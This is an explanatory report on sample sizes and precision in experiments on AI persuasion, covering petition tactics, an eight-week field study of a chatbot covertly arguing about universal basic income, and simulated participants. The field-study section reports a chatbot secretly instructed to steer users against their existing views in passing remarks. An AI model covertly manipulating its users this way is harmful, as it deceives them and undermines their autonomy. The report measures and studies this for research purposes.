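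Comparing the tactics directly is more informative. In the first experiment, an information prompt about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200. Both raised signing by about the same amount, 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second experiment, the information prompt was again among the best at changing attitudes but ranked last on signing.

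| Tactic in the second experiment | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free choice among all the tactics | 23.7 |
| Making a concrete plan to act | 21.2 |
| Asking for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

The information prompt was about 4 points less effective at getting signatures than the average of the other seven tactics, with a standard error of roughly 1.7. Its large advantage on attitudes clearly did not carry over to signing, though it's less certain that facts are worse than other tactics at getting people to sign. The order of the top tactics is also uncertain, because with about 1,000 people per tactic, free choice's 2.5-point lead has a standard error of about 2.2. Detecting a true 2.5-point difference would take about 6,300 people per tactic.

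### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it quietly argues for a political position whenever an opportunity arises.

Researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, a computer assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without that instruction. At the end, 632 of those 1,738 had one openly persuasive conversation about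 basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

The researchers secretly instructed the model to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

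#### The effect of assignment and the effect of exposure

Only 60% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot ever had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. After five weeks, only one-third had. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics about money to the chatbots in all groups, which created more openings to mention basic income. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

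The 0.034 result is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot with everyone assigned to the ordinary one, including the 40% who never encountered the argument. Excluding them would bias the comparison, because people who discuss jobs and money with a chatbot may differ from those who don't, and their views on basic income may be changing for other reasons.

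If assignment affects only people who encounter the argument, the intention-to-treat effect is the share exposed, p, times the average effect on those people. For a standardised effect d among the exposed, the number of people per group becomes:

n = 15.7 / (p² × d²)

The required sample is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the exposure rate. The next table assumes that exposed people's attitudes shift by 0.10 standard deviations and that researchers don't adjust for earlier attitudes.

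| Share exposed | Intention-to-treat effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.100 | 1,570 |
| 60% | 0.060 | 4,400 |
| One-third | 0.033 | 14,000 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 157,000 |

Researchers can estimate the effect on exposed people by dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in exposure between the groups. Velez and colleagues used a stricter definition of exposure, which required the chatbot to have argued for the assigned side. By that definition, assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on exposed people was 0.068 standard deviations. The division raises the standard error in the same proportion as the effect, from 0.018 to 0.035, so it doesn't make the effect easier to detect.

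Even an effect of 0.068 is only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Low exposure therefore explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

#### The precision of the estimate

The final survey had 2,566 respondents, 1,154 with the persuasive chatbot and 1,412 without it. If the attitude index has a standard deviation of 1, the unadjusted standard error would be √(1/1,154 + 1/1,412) = 0.040, but the actual standard error was 0.018. Since (0.018/0.040)² is about 0.2, adjusting for people's earlier attitudes removed about four-fifths of the variance. Without it, the same precision would have required more than 12,000 respondents.

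The researchers also used the group that later had the open conversation as controls, since its chatbot had been ordinary until then. This added as much precision to the main comparison as recruiting about 25% more people would have.

The minimum detectable effect for a two-sided test was 2.80 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05. If the true effect is 0.034, the study had about a 50% chance of reaching significance in that test and would have needed about twice as many respondents for 80% power.

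Velez and colleagues had instead preregistered a one-sided test, which detects only movement toward the side the chatbot argued. The P value was 0.025, so a two-sided test would have put it right at the threshold of 0.05. The one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction before they had any results, but it cannot detect a backlash, which is a real possibility when people notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them.

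The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.069, so the result is compatible with almost no effect but rules out one anywhere near 0.36. This holds whichever test the researchers use, so it matters little which side of the threshold the result falls on.

The results are much less precise when expressed as votes. The researchers counted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a yes vote, and neutrality or opposition as a no vote. Covert persuasion moved an estimated 1% of people to the side the chatbot argued for, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points. The open conversation moved 21%. If covert persuasion changed votes in the same proportion as it changed attitudes, its effect would be about 2 points, well within the interval.

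#### Why the covert arguments did so little

This was probably not because the models were poor persuaders, since they could clearly persuade people in a full conversation about basic income. Velez and colleagues had tested them beforehand with 1,000 people on Prolific, who each had a single conversation about that policy or another subject. The default model, DeepSeek V3.2, moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, and the optional one, Claude Sonnet 5, by 0.82.

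A passing remark is a much weaker treatment. When the chatbot did raise basic income, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The chatbot also often hedged its arguments against the policy by acknowledging the benefits first.

The researchers also point out that people whose earlier conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded, although they encountered more arguments. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. If each conversation added equally to the effect, the gap between these groups would be about 0.03 standard deviations, which is smaller than the estimate's margin of error of roughly 0.09.

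The difference between the effects of covert and open persuasion may be partly due to fading. People answered the attitude questions immediately after the open conversation, but in the covert condition they often answered days or weeks after the chatbot had last mentioned basic income. Among the 24% of respondents who had given the chatbot an opportunity to bring it up within the previous 24 hours, the intention-to-treat effect was 0.099. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results and these people may differ from other users. A planned survey four weeks later could have shown how long both effects last, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

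Some users noticed the attempt to persuade them. The treatment group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and more intent on persuading them (by 0.13) than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it measurably less during the study. A company that wanted a larger effect could make its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, but more users would probably notice.

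The study may overstate what a company could achieve, because participants probably encountered more arguments than ordinary users would. They received $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and the added features steered them toward economics. The study may also understate what a company could achieve, because the instruction was deliberately restrained, the models had no special training in persuasion, and participants knew they might encounter persuasive information.

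Testing which covert tactic works best would be too expensive with this design. If one tactic were 27% more effective than another, as the information prompt was in the 2025 experiments, the difference would be about 0.009 standard deviations. Detecting it would take about 37,000 respondents per tactic, even with the same adjustment for earlier attitudes. At this study's maximum of $56 per person in payments after assignment, each tactic would cost about $2 million.

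### How advertising effects shrink outside surveys

Research on campaign advertising offers an older comparison between survey effects and real influence. Hewitt and colleagues calculated how many votes a campaign gains by testing its advertisements, without assuming that viewers at home respond as strongly as people in a survey. They took an earlier estimate that television advertising costs about $200 per additional vote and converted it into an effect of 0.015 percentage points. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives the average effect in their surveys for the 2020 races below presidential level as 1.51 points, corrected from 1.53. The survey effect was therefore about 100 times as large as the estimated effect of television advertising.

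If one viewing has an effect of 0.015 percentage points, gaining one vote takes about 6,700 viewings, and a cost of $200 per vote works out to 3 cents per viewing. Without adjustment, an experiment would need about 174 million people per group to have 80% power to detect such an effect on individual votes.

The ratio of 100 reflects several differences between surveys and ordinary life. People may ignore a television advertisement, and its effect may fade before they vote. The ratio also depends on which surveys researchers use. The same field estimate would give a ratio of about 150 with the average survey effect from 2018, and about 57 with the average from the 2020 presidential race.

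There is little reason to expect the same ratio for chatbots. People who use a chatbot are already reading its replies, so inattention may matter less than it does for television. They are protected mainly because they rarely discuss politics with it. The tenfold gap that Velez and colleagues found can't be used instead, because it compares brief covert remarks with a full open conversation. A ratio for chatbots would have to compare the same kind of conversation inside and outside a survey.

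Hewitt and colleagues assume that differences between advertisements shrink in proportion to the average effect. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but they cite research in which the messages that did best in surveys usually also did best at changing behaviour. The assumption may not hold for AI tactics, because in the petition experiments the information prompt lost its advantage when the outcome was signing.

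### Small effects across millions of users

The field experiment supports the view that surveys overstate how much chatbots influence people in everyday use. Research on traditional campaigning also supports this view. On the political science site Good Authority, Kalla and David Broockman summarised 49 field experiments on direct contact with voters. In general elections, campaigns could persuade people months in advance, but the effect disappeared by election day. Contact did seem to work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels.

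Basic income resembles a ballot measure more than a contest between parties, so covert persuasion might have even less effect in a presidential race. There would also be fewer opportunities for it, since only about 0.7% of the conversations in the field experiment were about the 2026 midterm elections, even though they took place in the months before the vote.

The opposing view is that a tiny effect can matter when a company applies it to everyone who uses its chatbot. If a chatbot had a million users and covert persuasion moved 1% of them, as in the yes-or-no estimate, that would be 10,000 people. Open conversations are far more persuasive, but about 48,000 users would have to agree to one to move as many people. Covert persuasion could therefore have more influence in total because it doesn't depend on users choosing to discuss the policy.

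That argument is sound, but the evidence for the 1% is weak. Applied to a million users, the interval ranges from a loss of 16,000 supporters to a gain of 37,000, and nobody has measured how much of the effect would last until an election. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that covert remarks could transform public opinion, but it can't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close vote. Narrowing the margin of error to half a percentage point would require about 73,000 respondents.

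## Whether simulated participants can reduce the human sample needed

Researchers can also use language models to simulate the people being persuaded. They give a model a profile, such as a 52-year-old Conservative voter from Leeds, show it a message about a policy, and ask how strongly that person would now agree with the policy.

Simulated answers cost very little, and they could reduce the number of human participants a study needs in two ways. Researchers can screen many tactics on simulated participants and test only the most promising ones on people, which requires a simulation that puts the tactics' average effects in roughly the right order. They can also add simulated answers to a human sample to make its estimates more precise, which requires a simulation that predicts which individuals will agree more than others. A model may be good at ranking tactics and bad at predicting differences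 between individuals, or the reverse.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for screening comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans answering the same questions. They then used the differences between the simulated groups to predict the effects in 469 comparisons. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, but they systematically overestimated effect sizes. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. Accuracy remained high for studies that were not public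 when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain this accuracy.

Models can also forecast an effect from a study's plan, without simulating participants. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested this on trials whose results appeared after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations and a mean error of 0.098 on 862 effects from 21 papers. These errors would be 1.6 and 2.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 30.

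Forecasts with errors of that size can still predict that a conversation with an AI persuades people, since the average effect in the 2025 conversation experiments was 9.4 points. But they may not identify the best tactic, which beat the runner-up by only 0.9 points in those experiments. Forecasts for two similar tactics may err in the same direction, which would make the predicted difference more accurate than either forecast, but Vivalt's results don't show how often this happens.

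### Ranking similar tactics

A high correlation across many experiments says little about how well a model ranks tactics within one experiment. Suppose each predicted effect equals the true effect plus an unrelated error. The correlation between predictions and true effects is then:

r = τ / √(τ² + e²)

τ is again the spread of the true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the errors. If effects across a varied set of experiments have a τ of 10 points, a correlation of 0.85 implies an e of about 6.2 points. The eight prompts in the 2025 experiments had a τ of only about 1.2 points. With the same errors, the correlation would fall to 0.19, and the higher-scoring of two prompts would have the larger true effect only 56% of the time. Even if half the error variance were common to all eight prompts and so cancelled out, the correlation would be only 0.26.

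Ashokkumar and colleagues found a decline of this kind in 15 megastudies with 606 effects, where the correlations were lower than in the main set but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Matching experts may be a low bar for persuasion, because campaign professionals are bad at predicting which messages work, according to *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024).

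Predicting only the direction of an effect is easier. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone or in groups. The simulation gave the right direction in all three individual experiments and in five of six group comparisons. They conclude that simulation can help researchers choose which treatments to test. But random guessing would get at least five of six directions right 11% of the time, and the original study dates from 2022, so its results may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Knowing only the direction also does little to help researchers choose among tactics that all persuade.

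Simulated listeners had more modest results in a test on debates. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) removed the last reply from real debates, had a model with the participant's profile write a new one, and used that reply to predict whether the person had been persuaded. The area under the curve was 66.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen successful debate scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about two times in three. Without the profile, the area was 60.5%. The study also compared simulated and human listeners talking with one AI persuader and found similar average scores, which it presents as support for using simulated listeners as a proxy. But because this comparison used only one persuader, it can't show whether simulated listeners would rank several persuaders correctly.

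### Tactics that work only on the simulator

A tactic can score well in simulation because it persuades people or because it exploits a quirk of the model simulating them, so picking the highest scorer selects for both. Suppose a researcher screens 100 tactics whose true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 1.2 points, and the simulated scores correlate with the true effects at 0.3. The top scorer would typically appear about 10 points better than average, but its true advantage would be only about 0.9 points.

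A small human pilot is noisy, but adding participants reduces the noise. Simulated participants all come from the same model, so adding more of them doesn't remove a quirk in how that model responds. Training a persuader against the simulator is even riskier, because training can favor messages that raise the score only by exploiting such a quirk.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five advanced language models with a crude program that only repeated, every turn, that the claim was true or false. The program ranked second of the six at persuading an ordinary simulated listener, and first when the listener's prompt also described how its beliefs were connected. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the simulated listener by less than 1 point out of 100, while repetition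 moved it by 89.

A third simulator, which stored several related beliefs as probabilities and updated them by a fixed rule, ranked the crude program last. That ranking is more plausible, but there is little evidence that this simulator predicts people better. A language model judged the simulator's conversations to be as humanlike as real ones. Compared with the outcomes of real people who had started with similar beliefs, its simulated outcomes had an average error of 0.143, against 0.145 for the other two simulators. The human participants talked only with GPT-5, so the study can't show which simulator ranks persuaders correctly.

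*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people in online discussions who had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility than these people did, and they favoured superficial formatting. A simulator with these biases would probably overrate the information prompt and underrate storytelling.

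Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that real chatbot users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it, while one GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each kind. The simulator's objections depended mainly on whether the chatbot's position was correct, so it might resist true but unwelcome arguments too little. Two Claude-based simulators were closer to real users in how much a challenge increased their objections, but they objected far more often overall. Researchers therefore need to check the particular simulator they plan to use.

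### Realistic answers can hide inaccurate effects

Even if simulated answers resemble those of real people, the simulated effects may be wrong. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on 11 interventions meant to change climate attitudes and behaviour. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions.

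Tuning simulated participants for realism could make their estimates of effects less accurate. Showing the models example answers from similar people improved their individual predictions but increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine cases. Current models may do better, since the ones tested were older and weaker. But accurate individual predictions don't guarantee accurate effect estimates, so a researcher who wants to screen tactics with a simulator has to test it against measured effects.

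Simulated behaviour was less accurate than simulated attitudes. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking climate action was 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 or higher in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, depending on the prompt. A simulator that links attitudes and actions too closely would probably miss a reversal like the one in the petition experiments, where the information prompt did well on attitudes but came last on signatures.

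### Adding simulated answers to a human sample

Researchers can use simulated answers without trusting them. In the mixed-subjects design, which David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon proposed in 2025, a model predicts the answers of the real participants and of a larger number of simulated ones. The researcher then combines the two sets with a method called prediction-powered inference:

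adjusted average = human average − λ × (simulated average for the real participants − simulated average for the additional ones)

The weight λ (lambda) is larger when the simulated answers predict the human ones better. Suppose 1,000 people have an average agreement of 60. The model predicts an average of 70 for those same people and 69 for another 10,000 simulated people from the same population. The 1-point gap suggests that the human sample contains slightly too many people who tend to agree. With a λ of 0.32, the adjusted average is 60 − 0.32 × (70 − 69) ≈ 59.7. The model's predictions are 10 points too high, but both simulated averages include this error, so it cancels out in the subtraction.

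The method therefore remains valid when the simulator is biased, but it assumes that the real and simulated participants represent the same population and that nobody trained the model on the human sample. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) also stress in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the method gives no guarantee for any single finite sample, and that researchers need enough human data to estimate the correction reliably.

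With n real and N additional simulated participants, the best choice of λ reduces the variance of the average from σ²/n to (σ²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(n + N)). The effective sample size is the number of people who would give the same precision on their own:

effective sample size = n / (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

Here r is the correlation between people's real and simulated answers within the same experimental group. The table assumes ten additional simulated participants for each real one. Its last column applies the formula to the information prompt's 2.29-point advantage, which takes about 770 people per group to detect without simulation.

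| Correlation (r) | Effective size of 1,000 people | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,038 | 742 |
| 0.35 | 1,125 | 684 |
| 0.50 | 1,294 | 595 |
| 0.70 | 1,803 | 427 |

If simulated and human responses have a correlation of 0.35, adding 10,000 simulated participants to a study of 1,000 people improves precision about as much as adding 125 more people. Even an unlimited number of simulated participants would be equivalent to only about 140 more people, because the effective sample size can't exceed n/(1 − r²), where n is the number of human participants and r is the correlation.

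Gains in real studies have been similar. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, according to Hullman and colleagues. By the formula, that increase implies a correlation of about 0.35. Another application, to two large social surveys, raised the effective sample size by at most 14%.

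The saving in a persuasion experiment may be smaller still, because the figure of 770 was already calculated with adjustment for earlier attitudes. The saving then depends on the correlation (r) between the model's answers and the part of people's final attitudes that their earlier attitudes don't predict. If the model is told each person's earlier attitude and repeats it, answering 80 for someone who began at 80, its answers may correlate strongly with people's final attitudes without reducing the number of participants needed.

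To estimate an average effect, researchers may not need additional simulated people. They can generate one simulated answer from each real participant's profile, in the same way for every group, and use it as an ordinary covariate. This reduces the human sample needed by as much as an unlimited number of simulated participants would. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) compares several estimators of this general kind and provides software for dividing a budget between human participants and predictions.

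### When simulated participants could replace people

Hullman and colleagues object to the common practice of treating a model's answers to new questions as evidence about people once it has reproduced some human results. They cite a replication of 156 psychology and management studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations.

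*Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (2024) gives two conditions for replacing human participants outright. One is that the model's training data must not contain material from the set of experiments to which the researcher wants to generalise. This is hard to verify for commercial models, whose developers rarely publish their training data. For example, the training data of a model trained after the 2025 conversation experiments may include the finding that the information prompt persuaded people most.

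The other condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones must leave the quantity of interest unchanged. Even small errors can violate this condition if they differ between treatments. If simulated answers are 2 points too high after factual arguments and 2 points too low after stories, the average error is zero, but the estimated advantage of facts is 4 points too large. That error is larger than the information prompt's advantage over the storytelling prompt in the 2025 experiments.

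A researcher could establish this condition only by knowing how people would answer, which would make the simulation unnecessary. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept uncorrected simulations for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis. That distinction is sound, and it matters particularly when comparing tactics, because even a bias of 1 point can reverse their ranking.

### Screening in simulation and confirming with people

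A two-stage design uses simulation only to decide what to test. Suppose a researcher has 100 candidate tactics, again with a τ of 1.2 points, and keeps the ten that score highest in simulation. The table shows how much better these ten would be than the average candidate.

| Correlation between simulated and human effects | Average advantage of the ten | Advantage of the best of the ten |
|---|---|---|
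| 0 (random choice) | 0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0.6 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.6 | 1.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 1 (perfect simulation) | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |

Even a weak simulator is useful for screening tactics. With a correlation of 0.3, the best of the ten tactics it selects is about 0.6 points better than the best of ten chosen at random, and the screening uses no human participants.

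Before screening, the researcher should test whether the simulator reproduces the results of human experiments that its training data could not have included, and also try a tactic on it that ought to fail, such as bare repetition. If that tactic scores near the top, the simulator is unsuitable. Using several simulators built on different models also helps, because a tactic that exploits a quirk of one may fail on the others.

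The second stage needs new participants, whose answers played no part in choosing the simulator or the tactics. The usual sample-size formula applies, with the smallest difference that matters as the effect. If that is 2 points, the standard deviation after adjustment is 16, and the researcher compares each tactic with a plain instruction using the Bonferroni correction, the numbers are:

| Tactics tested on people | People per group | Total participants |
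|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 2,390 | 242,000 |
| Ten chosen in simulation | 1,700 | 19,000 |

Screening reduces the number of participants needed mainly by reducing the number of groups. Each group is almost as large as before. If a difference of 1 point matters, testing the ten tactics requires about 75,000 participants. Adding simulated answers at this stage, with a correlation of 0.2 after adjustment for earlier attitudes, would reduce the 19,000 participants by only about 700.

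The human test shows which tactics worked only on the simulator, but it can't identify good ones that the simulator rejected. Replacing two of the ten tactics with randomly chosen rejects would give the researcher some chance of noticing such mistakes. Hullman and colleagues also recommend that labs report both the human results and how they used simulation. Over many studies, these reports would show how far simulated rankings of similar tactics can be trusted.
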